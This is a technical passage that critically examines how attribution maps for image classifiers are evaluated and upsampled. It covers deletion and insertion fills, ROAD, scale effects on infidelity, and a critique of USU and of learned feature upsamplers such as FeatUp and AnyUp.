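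The best deletion order depends on the fill, even for a linear model. Take $f(x)=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1,5)$, where the score is 8. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 5, so the best order removes $x_2$ first, which matches the ranking from gradient times input. If the fill instead darkens a pixel by 0.5, the drops are 1.5 and 0.5, and the best order starts with $x_1$, which matches the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are optimal for deletion with a zero fill, while the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when the fill adds uniform noise. Both rankings are valid, because the first measures the effect of removing a pixel and the second measures its effect per unit of change.

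Insertion rankings were more stable across fills because about 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the partly restored image was still unlike the training data, as measured by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's features. This is worrying because it means the score depends mainly on how quickly a map's top pixels make a strange image recognisable. Deletion starts from the intact photograph, and most of its score accumulates while the image is still fairly similar to the training data.

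Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the images more unnatural. The fills were not neutral either, because the network often confidently predicted a class from an image made only of fill. Images filled in by a generative model look more natural, but the model can put back the evidence that was removed. If a classifier distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow behind them, the generative model would replace the snow with more snow, and the prediction would hardly change.

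Picard and colleagues proposed an image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer outputs zeros. It offered a better balance between removing information and keeping the input similar to the network's training images. But only the complete image produces those zeros, so a piece of it pasted into a photograph may not be neutral.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

Some tests, including remove-and-retrain and DiffROAR, train a new network on the masked images so that the holes are familiar to it. But the new network can then learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues give an example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. If the map is perfect, the test removes the object, but the hole is in the same place, so the retrained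 network still gets the answer right. The map would then score badly even though it had found the evidence.

If $x'$ is the masked and filled image, $M$ the mask and $C$ the class, the information about the class that remains in the image is

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add if the filled image were already known. With a constant fill, the holes are easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and too small to offset the second.

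The effect can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy. A network trained on the full images reached 85%.

The ROAD (Remove and Debias) correction makes missing pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The weights are 1/6 for the four beside it and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages.

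To check the correction, the researchers ranked the attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. ROAD's fill raised this to 0.61. Results with and without retraining also correlated well (0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so ROAD skips retraining and takes less than 1% of the time needed with it.

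Two versions of a test can share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that the rankings are right. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that ROAD works only for images. ROAD fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and a missing word cannot be recovered by averaging the words around it.

### Do removal tests favour smooth maps?

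The insertion test seems to favour smooth maps, and the deletion test scattered ones. Restoring the top 5% of a 224×224 image means restoring about 2,500 pixels. In a smooth map, these could form a patch 50 pixels wide, enough to show a dog's face. In a scattered map, they would be about 4.5 pixels apart, and no part of the dog would be clear. Deletion should favour the scattered map because scattered holes disturb a network more than a single patch does. Consistent with this, Herdt and colleagues' smoothed gradients did better on insertion but worse on deletion. Subtracting one score from the other would cancel the two biases only if they were equally strong.

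ROAD's fill probably favours smooth maps even in a deletion test. It can easily reconstruct an isolated pixel from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys little information, while removing a large patch destroys most of its detail. Rong and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and trained a new network each time. Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image ranked last of four variants with a constant fill and first with ROAD's fill. Its masks revealed the class especially clearly, so less leakage could explain the change in rank, but a preference for smooth maps would have the same effect.

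Maps that contain no information about the model would help to settle the question:

- A blurred random map. The experimenter generates random noise, blurs it with the same filter as the attribution map and runs both the blurred and the original noise through the test. If the blurred noise scores better, the test favours smoothness in itself.
- A centred blob, identical for every image. A good score would show how much a method could gain just because photographers tend to put objects in the middle.

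A smoothed attribution map should be compared with random noise of the same smoothness, because part of its advantage over an unsmoothed map may come from the blur. Muzellec and colleagues used a two-dimensional Gaussian, a smooth blob, as an uninformative control when they tested whether filtered gradients predict small changes in the score. The same control would work for the insertion test.

### Infidelity depends on the scale of the map

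Unlike deletion and insertion, infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, uses the attribution values themselves. Let $I$ be a random perturbation, where $I_i$ is the amount subtracted from pixel $i$. For a map $R$,

$$\text{INFD}(R)=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\Big(\sum_i I_iR_i-\big(S_c(x)-S_c(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The sum is the drop in the class score that the map predicts, and the term in the inner brackets is the actual drop. A lower result is better. The formula makes sense only if the map's values are in the right units, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) implies when it describes the attribution as a prediction of the change in score.

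Suppose the score is $2x_1+x_2$, the input is $(1,1)$, and each perturbation sets one of the two pixels to zero with equal probability. The score drops by 2 or 1, depending on the pixel, so the map $(2,1)$ has an infidelity of zero. Multiplying the map by 10 gives $(20,10)$, which would look exactly the same as a heatmap but has errors of 18 and 9, and so an infidelity of $(324+81)/2=202.5$.

| Map | Infidelity | Infidelity after fitting a scale factor |
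|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), correct | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 10), correct but ten times too large | 202.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2), wrong order | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 0), blank | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without rescaling, the blank map and the map with the wrong order both score better than the enlarged correct one. The last column shows the error after multiplying each map by the factor that minimises it, which removes the problem. The factor must be positive, or a map with every sign reversed would also score zero. The evaluation library attribench fits such a factor. Captum's *Metrics* page lists a normalisation option that is off by default, and Quantus, the library that Nishankar and colleagues used, also leaves normalisation off.

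Buono and colleagues used infidelity from Quantus as their main measure of upsampling quality on photographs. They report an infidelity of 6.91 million for bilinear Grad-CAM maps of VGG16 on ImageNet. Infidelity is a mean squared error, and the square root of this value is about 2,600. Hiding part of a photograph could not plausibly change a class score by nearly that much, so nearly all of the error must come from the size of the attribution values. The paper's separate figures for VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer average about 92 million, but elsewhere it gives an average of 1,384 for the same method, dataset and networks. Multiplying the maps by about 257 would be enough to produce that gap.

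Scale may also affect claims about smoothing. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image lowered its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The averaged gradient may be more accurate, but averaging also shrinks values whose sign varies between copies, and smaller values alone can lower infidelity.

Infidelity is most useful when the perturbations match the question. Yeh and colleagues placed photographs of birds and frogs beside captions and trained one network to rely on the photograph and another on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from attribution maps which half a network had used. They were right 47% of the time with gradient maps, 53% with Integrated Gradients, and 88% with maps that minimised infidelity for removing the left or right half. Those perturbations directly tested which half mattered, so the result provides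 little evidence about finer detail.

### A test for upsampling alone

Standard metrics score the attribution method and the upsampling together, as Buono and colleagues point out. The masked-network and DiFull tests don't separate the two either, because they check only whether the map assigns attribution to parts of the image that cannot affect the output.

A test can isolate the effect of upsampling only if the coarse map is correct. One way to ensure this is to use a model whose exact pixel contributions are known, such as a linear classifier, where pixel $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. The experimenter averages these contributions within each cell, enlarges the resulting coarse map with each upsampling method and compares the results with the original fine map. Any difference must come from the averaging or the upsampling, and the averaging is the same for every method.

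The comparison should use attribution values, because much of the error does not show up in pixel rankings. When bilinear upsampling enlarges a single hot cell, 44% of the attribution leaves the cell, but about 88% of the 1,024 highest-ranked pixels are still inside it. A deletion test, which uses only the ranking, would therefore miss most of the boundary bleeding.

It should also report errors between cells separately from errors within them. For example, a cell's total attribution of 1,024 might belong entirely to an 8×8-pixel eye at its centre.

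| | On the eye | Elsewhere in the cell | In other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fine map | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64 | 960 | 0 |
| Bilinear | 56 | 520 | 448 |

The two methods misplace almost the same amount, 960 and 968 units, so a single error score would hardly distinguish them. But nearest-neighbour upsampling preserves the cell total exactly, while bilinear upsampling moves 448 units into cells that should be empty.

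Buono and colleagues' experiment with geometric shapes has some of these features. They penalised the network during training for large gradients outside the shape, then treated the whole shape as the correct map. They also gave some versions of their method the true outlines, which separates mistakes in finding the outlines from mistakes in distributing attribution. But a network could recognise a triangle from its corners alone, so it did not necessarily use the whole shape. The shapes were always centred. Moving them a few pixels at a time would test each method at different positions relative to the cell edges, where bleeding and misalignment have different effects.

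## Replacing interpolation in image maps

Interpolation spreads a cell's attribution according to distance alone, so a patch of empty sky can receive as much as the bird beside it. Buono and colleagues propose keeping each cell's total inside the cell and giving more of it to the pixels that matter most to the prediction. They offer a proof that their method, Universal Semantic-Aware Upsampling (USU), is the only rule that meets four requirements, and they report very large gains on standard tests. The proof has gaps, and the gains probably have a different cause from the one they give.

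### Four requirements

USU needs two things besides the coarse map: a division of the image into segments, such as a bird's head or a patch of sky, and a score from 0 to 1 for each segment. A cell can contain parts of several segments. Let $C_k$ be the pixels of cell $k$, $M_k$ the cell total, $s(x)$ the score of the segment that contains pixel $x$, and $\tilde A(x)$ the pixel's attribution in the enlarged map. The requirements are:

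- Completeness. The pixels of each cell add up to the cell total, $\sum_{x\in C_k}\tilde A(x)=M_k$.
- Monotonicity. Within a cell whose total is not negative, a pixel with a higher or equal segment score gets at least as much attribution.
- Locality. A pixel's attribution depends only on the total and the segment scores of its own cell.
- Constant conditioning strength. Each pixel's weight is a function $\varphi$ of its segment score, and a given gap $\Delta$ between scores always changes the weight by the same factor, $\varphi(s+\Delta)/\varphi(s)=e^{\Delta/\varepsilon}$.

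Buono and colleagues prove that interpolation breaks the first three properties. Their completeness proof has a small error, because it puts attribution on a single pixel while the paper defines a coarse map as constant across each cell. The conclusion still holds for bilinear upsampling, which moves 43.75% of a single hot cell's total into other cells. Locality fails in the same example because whether a zero-scoring cell stays blank depends on whether its neighbour is hot, even if nothing inside the cell has changed.

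The proof for monotonicity is simpler. Interpolation never uses the segment scores, so if it gives one pixel 0.8 and another in the same cell 0.6, a critic can choose segment scores that rank the second pixel higher. But this argument would also count against a perfectly accurate fine map if the segment scores disagreed with it.

Nearest-neighbour upsampling meets all three requirements. It preserves every cell's total, computes each pixel's value only from the cell that contains it, and gives all pixels in a cell the same value, which monotonicity allows.

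### Dividing up one cell

USU gives each pixel a share of its cell's total through a softmax over the segment scores:

$$\tilde A(x)=M_k\,\frac{e^{s(x)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{y\in C_k}e^{s(y)/\varepsilon}}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the scores affect each pixel's share of a cell's total. Suppose a cell has 1,024 pixels and a total of 1,024. A bird's wing with a score of 0.7 covers 256 of the pixels, and sky with a score of 0.5 covers the other 768. At a temperature of 0.1, which Buono and colleagues used for their synthetic images, a wing pixel gets $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as much as a sky pixel.

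| Temperature | Each wing pixel | Each sky pixel | Wing's share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.79 | 0.07 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 25% |

At infinite temperature, USU becomes nearest-neighbour upsampling. The four requirements do not set the temperature, so they do not determine whether the wing gets a quarter of the cell's attribution or nearly all of it.

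The exponential also never reaches zero, so if the cell's total is positive, every pixel gets some attribution, including pixels that had no effect on the output. In maps with negative values, the rule gives the most negative attribution to the segment with the highest score, which may not be what an analyst wants.

### Does the proof force this formula?

The proof begins with an assumption that the paper acknowledges is outside the four requirements, namely that doubling a cell's total doubles every pixel's attribution. Under this assumption, $\tilde A(x)=M_k\,w(x)$, where the weights $w(x)$ depend only on segment scores.

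The next step is invalid. It relies on locality to make the ratio of two pixels' weights independent of what else is in the cell, but locality lets a pixel's attribution depend on all the scores in its cell. The mathematician Duncan Luce introduced this kind of independence in the theory of choice, where it is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A rule based on rank satisfies completeness, monotonicity and locality, but no fixed function $\varphi$ can produce it. The rule gives pixels a weight of 1 if their segment has the lowest score in the cell, 2 for the next lowest and so on, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a cell contains segments with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel in the top segment gets three times as much weight as one in the bottom segment. Without the middle segment, it gets only twice as much. The proof therefore needs independence as a separate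 premise.

If independence holds, the rest of the derivation is mostly valid. If $R(a,b)$ is the ratio of the weights for scores $a$ and $b$, then $R(a,b)\,R(b,c)=R(a,c)$, so $R(a,b)$ must have the form $\varphi(a)/\varphi(b)$. Completeness then requires dividing each weight by the sum of the weights. The paper also concludes that $\varphi$ must increase strictly with the score, but monotonicity as stated allows a constant $\varphi$, which gives nearest-neighbour upsampling.

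If conditioning strength is constant, a continuous $\varphi$ must be exponential. Equal gaps in score then always multiply the weight by the same factor, so the logarithm of $\varphi$ rises in equal steps and must be a straight line. With $\varphi(s)=s^2$, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the weight by 4, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the weight by only 1.27.

Whether equal gaps should have equal effects depends on what the scores measure. If a segment's score is proportional to its contribution per pixel, then $\varphi(s)=s$ is the natural choice, because pixels that contribute twice as much should get twice as much. The exponential with a temperature of 0.1 would instead give a pixel scoring 0.4 about 7.4 times as much as one scoring 0.2.

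### Letting attribution move between cells

Preserving every cell total also preserves every mistake in the coarse map. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off the lower feature rows of a VGG16 so that the model did not use them. Grad-CAM still assigns heat to those rows, and preserving the cell totals would keep it there.

Buono and colleagues therefore offer a relaxed variant, importance-weighted mass redistribution, which replaces each cell total. A cell's importance $\lambda_k$ is the highest score of any segment that touches the cell. With $|C_k|$ for the number of pixels in the cell and $\varepsilon_\Lambda$ for a second temperature, the new total is

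$$\tilde M_k=M_{\text{total}}\,\frac{|C_k|\,e^{\lambda_k/\varepsilon_\Lambda}}{\sum_j|C_j|\,e^{\lambda_j/\varepsilon_\Lambda}}$$

The formula uses the cell's old total only as part of the overall sum $M_{\text{total}}$. Suppose a map has two cells of equal size, with totals of 900 and 100 and importances of 0.5 and 0.7. At a temperature of 0.1, the new totals are 119 and 881, and they would be the same if the old ones had been 100 and 900. Taken literally, the formula replaces the pattern of the Grad-CAM map with one set by the segment scores.

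The paper states that the variant reduces to ordinary USU when all cells are equally important, but under its formula every cell would then get the same total per pixel. It also reports an average error in cell totals of 0.00038 for the variant, compared with 0.123 for bilinear upsampling. Such a small error is hard to reconcile with a formula that ignores the old totals, so the software may work differently from the formula.

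### What produced the gains?

USU scores segments by masking parts of the image, filling the gaps and running the network again to record its response. It starts with large segments and splits those where it detects a sharp change in score, using a 3×3 filter with rows (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1). This filter returns zero along a straight horizontal or vertical border, so it detects only corners and slanted or curved borders.

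With a small convolutional network trained on the synthetic shapes, USU's maps had an overlap of 0.86 with the true shape, compared with 0.79 for bilinear upsampling. The highest point fell on the shape in every image with USU, and in 78% of images with bilinear upsampling. With the true segments supplied, the overlap was 0.96 for USU and 1.00 for the relaxed variant. The variant's perfect score is unsurprising because its formula essentially reproduces the segments and scores it is given.

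The table shows results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Grad-CAM and VGG16. Pixel flipping is a deletion test. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Upsampling | Preserves cell totals | Infidelity | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 7.15 million | 0.62 |
| Bilinear | No | 6.91 million | 0.60 |
| Bicubic | No | 7.82 million | 0.61 |
| Lanczos | No | 8.14 million | 0.62 |
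| USU | Yes | About 0.12 million | 0.27 |

The figure for USU is approximate because the ImageNet results for USU and its relaxed variant seem to be switched between the main text and the supplement. The main text gives 0.114 million for USU and 0.128 million for the relaxed variant.

Buono and colleagues attribute the drop in infidelity to removing errors at cell boundaries. Nearest-neighbour upsampling removes the same errors, yet its infidelity was slightly worse than bilinear upsampling's in all nine combinations of dataset and network. It also had the lowest overlap on the synthetic shapes, 0.75. Lanczos had the smallest error in cell totals of the three interpolation methods but the worst infidelity in all nine combinations. Preserving totals therefore cannot explain the gains.

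The segment scores are the more likely explanation. They come from masking the image, and both tests in the table also alter the image and measure the response. A map built from masking results should do well on such tests whatever coarse map it started from. The gains were also similar for all seven attribution methods that the researchers tried. They take this as evidence that USU works with any source, but the gains would also be similar if they came mostly from the segment scores.

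Infidelity also depends on the scale of the maps, which may explain part of the drop. But pixel-flipping depends only on how the pixels are ranked, so scale cannot explain that result, and USU probably does rank them better. A fairer comparison would include a map of the segment scores alone, without Grad-CAM. If it did as well as USU, the redistribution would add nothing. Randomly shuffling the scores among the segments would also show how much of the gain comes from the outlines.

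Preserving totals also treats each cell as a separate receptive field, although real receptive fields extend far beyond their cells. If a cell covers only sky but has high attribution because its receptive field includes a bird's beak, USU spreads that attribution evenly over the sky. The relaxed variant could move the attribution to the bird, but only by changing the cell totals that the method was designed to preserve.

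### Where else detail can come from

Any real improvement in resolution has to use information that the coarse map lacks. The alternatives to interpolation differ in where they get it.

| Approach | New information from the model | Information from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Larger inputs | Activations and gradients on a finer grid | None |
| Several layers | Finer grids from shallower layers | None |
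| Shifted copies | The same grid at new positions | None |
| Regions | Pixel scores, or responses to masking | Outlines of regions |
| Learned feature upsampling | Usually none after training | Colours and edges |

CAMERAS, from Jalwana and colleagues, runs the network on enlarged copies of the image. In a network that halves its input five times, a copy about 1,000 pixels wide produces a grid of roughly 31×31 cells, so each cell covers about 7 pixels of the original instead of 32. CAMERAS enlarges the image in several steps and skips any copy that changes the predicted class. It resizes the last layer's activations and gradients to the original image size with bilinear interpolation and averages each over the copies. If $\bar A_k$ and $\bar W_k$ are the averages for channel $k$, the map is

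$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar W_k\odot\bar A_k\Big)$$

Like HiResCAM, CAMERAS keeps a separate gradient at each position. But interpolating before multiplying can create false heat where the original product is zero. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 in one cell and 0 in the next, while its gradient is 0 in the first cell and 1 in the second. The product is zero in both cells. After bilinear upsampling, the activation and gradient are both 0.5 at the shared border, so their product there is 0.25. Finer grids narrow this band of false heat but do not remove it.

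In the pointing game with ResNet50, CAMERAS raised accuracy over Grad-CAM from 90.4% to 94.2% on PASCAL VOC and from 57.3% to 69.9% on COCO. With VGG16 the differences were small: accuracy fell from 86.6% to 86.2% on PASCAL VOC and rose from 54.2% to 55.4% on COCO. These results provide little evidence about the map's finer detail.

Jalwana and colleagues argue that larger inputs must make the map at least as accurate, because interpolation has smaller gaps to fill. This assumes that the network processes the image in the same way at every size. But its receptive fields stay the same width in pixels, so they cover less of the scene when the image is larger. Even if the prediction stays the same, the network may have reached it differently.

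Tests on other models show that larger inputs can make maps worse. *FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) measured average drop, the confidence a classifier loses when only the highlighted parts of the image remain, so lower is better. With a small vision transformer, enlarging the input gave an average drop of 13.66, compared with 10.24 for bilinear upsampling. In a similar test in *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025), an eightfold enlargement raised average drop from 19.0 to 48.8. CAMERAS uses smaller enlargements and averages over several sizes, which may explain why it avoids this problem.

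Moderately enlarging the input can help transformers too. *LoftUp* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that doubling the input to DINOv2 raised its overlap with labelled regions on COCO from 51.2% to 55.4%, and quadrupling it gave 56.8%. Those figures measure how well the features separate types of object and background, not how well a map explains a decision.

Methods that combine several layers, such as LayerCAM and Poly-CAM, avoid changing the input, but Buono and colleagues note that these methods still interpolate each layer's map. The extra detail comes from the model, though a sharp outline from a shallow layer may mark something the network detected but did not use for the class being explained. Jalwana and colleagues cite evidence that combining layers often makes maps worse, so CAMERAS uses only the last layer.

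### Shifted copies and regions

Augmented Grad-CAM and Jitter-CAM transform the image slightly and combine the resulting maps, which can reveal where the heat lies inside a cell.

Suppose a row of eight pixels is divided into cells four pixels wide, and only the fourth pixel matters, with an attribution of 8. The unshifted grid has cell totals of 8 and 0, which place the attribution somewhere in pixels 1 to 4. After the grid shifts by three pixels, one cell covers pixels 4 to 7 and also has a total of 8. If no pixel has a negative attribution, all the attribution must be at pixel 4.

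Simply averaging the shifted maps does not recover this answer. Over all four possible shifts, drawing each cell as a uniform block and averaging the results gives

$$0.5,\;1,\;1.5,\;2,\;1.5,\;1,\;0.5,\;0$$

The peak is now on the right pixel, but bilinear upsampling would put it at the centre of the cell. The heat is still spread over seven pixels. To sharpen it further, a method has to look for a fine map that reproduces all the shifted coarse maps.

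Docherty and colleagues use plain averaging for transformer features, with nearest-neighbour enlargement as in the example. The computing time is proportional to the number of shifts, so their method takes less time than making the patches overlap heavily. All these methods rely on a cell's score following the image content as it moves, which is only approximately true because of aliasing in the forward pass.

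XRAI instead groups pixels into regions and adds up the Integrated Gradients scores in each region. The scores already have full resolution, so the grouping is meant to reduce noise, much as blurring did in Rao and colleagues' tests. But the region borders come from dividing up the photograph, so if a classifier relies on a bird's beak and the region covers the whole head, the map will highlight the whole head.

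### Sharp edges from the model or from the photograph?

Learned feature upsamplers increase the resolution of a network's features before the attribution map is computed. They take the coarse features and the full-resolution image and produce a feature vector for every pixel. In the simplest designs, the vector at pixel $x$ is a weighted average $\sum_k a_{xk}F_k$ of the coarse vectors $F_k$, where the weights $a_{xk}$ sum to 1 over $k$.

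If the attribution map then applies fixed class weights $w_c$ to the features, the order of the two steps does not matter:

$$w_c\cdot\sum_k a_{xk}F_k=\sum_k a_{xk}\,(w_c\cdot F_k)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the coarse map's scores. Apart from a final ReLU, enlarging the features therefore gives the same result as enlarging the finished map with the same weights. No pixel can score higher than the highest-scoring cell, so an 8×8-pixel eye that accounts for a whole cell's attribution still cannot stand out as it should. Cell totals can also change, because each pixel's weights add up to 1 but a cell's total weight across pixels is not fixed.

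What distinguishes these methods from bilinear interpolation is how they choose the weights. The fast version of FeatUp reduces a neighbouring cell's weight if it is far away or if its colour differs from the pixel's, using a comparison that it learned in training:

$$a_{xk}\;\propto\;k_{\text{colour}}(x,k)\;k_{\text{distance}}(x,k)$$

For example, a pixel on a dark wing might lie halfway between a wing cell scoring 1 and a sky cell scoring 0. Bilinear upsampling gives it 0.5. If weights based on colour similarity favour the wing cell by nine to one, the pixel gets 0.9, and a sky pixel also halfway between the cells gets 0.1. The map's edge is sharp because the photograph has an edge there, and the weights do not use the network's features.

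JAFAR compares each pixel with every cell, using the photograph's colours and textures and the network's features. Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that pixels in JAFAR sometimes draw on distant, unrelated parts of the image, which could spread heat across an attribution map. Their method, *AnyUp*, builds on JAFAR but limits each pixel to nearby cells. A single trained AnyUp model works with many different networks.

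Wimmer and colleagues also tested how much the network's features help in choosing the weights. They measured how well a simple classifier could label the regions of COCO images from the enlarged features. The overlap with the correct labels was 59.48% for bilinear upsampling and 62.16% for AnyUp. When AnyUp chose its weights from colour and position alone, it still reached 61.97%, which is 93% of the gain. When the task was to estimate distances in a scene, colour and position accounted for about 79% of the gain. On these tasks, most of the improvement therefore came from the photograph rather than the network's features.

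Guided upsampling is reasonable for labelling objects, whose borders usually coincide with changes in colour. It is riskier for attribution, because a network may use only part of an object. For example, a guided upsampler tends to spread attribution across an evenly coloured wing even if the network used only the tip.

LoftUp gets some of its edges from Segment Anything, a separate model that outlines objects. To make LoftUp's training targets, Huang and colleagues enlarge the features with bicubic interpolation and sharpen them with Segment Anything's masks. Inside each mask, the target is 80% the mask's average and 20% the original value, which encourages LoftUp to make each outlined part more uniform.

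LoftUp also changes what the features mean. Wimmer and colleagues applied a classifier trained on the original DINOv2 features to upsampled ones. The overlap with the correct labels was 39.73% for bilinear upsampling, 40.83% for AnyUp and 4.27% for LoftUp. An attribution map depends on the original network's weights, so features that are incompatible with those weights are of little use for explaining the network's decisions.

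The fast version of FeatUp had an average drop of 9.83, slightly better than the 10.24 of bilinear upsampling. In Couairon and colleagues' test, JAFAR scored 17.4 and bilinear upsampling 19.0. But this measure favours maps that highlight a lot of the image, since a map that highlighted everything would not reduce the classifier's confidence at all. In the same test, the upsampler with the best average drop (8.5) also highlighted the most of the image, and the one with the worst (66.9) highlighted the least. JAFAR is an exception, because it improved on bilinear upsampling while highlighting less of the image. Even so, a map that follows an object's outline leaves a neat cut-out that a classifier may recognise easily, whether or not it used the whole object to classify the original image.

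A slower version of FeatUp does get new information from the model. For each photograph, it trains a small network that turns a pixel's position and colour into a feature vector. FeatUp runs the original model on many slightly shifted, cropped or flipped copies of the photograph, then adjusts the small network until its fine features, transformed and shrunk in the same way, match the model's output. Plain averaging does not include this search for a consistent fine map. This version had the lowest average drop in Fu and colleagues' test, 8.84. Huang and colleagues found that it takes about 54 seconds per image, compared with less than a tenth of a second for LoftUp. Several fine maps may still fit all the copies, and colour can affect which one the small network produces.

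The coarse features may contain more detail than any of these averages can use. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a patch's feature vector almost certainly encodes where things are within the patch. A more complex upsampler might extract that information, and the resulting detail would come from the model.

An experimenter could test how much the guide photograph determines a map's edges by keeping the coarse features from one image and guiding the upsampler with another. If the edges follow the second image, they come from the guide photograph and are not evidence of what the network used.
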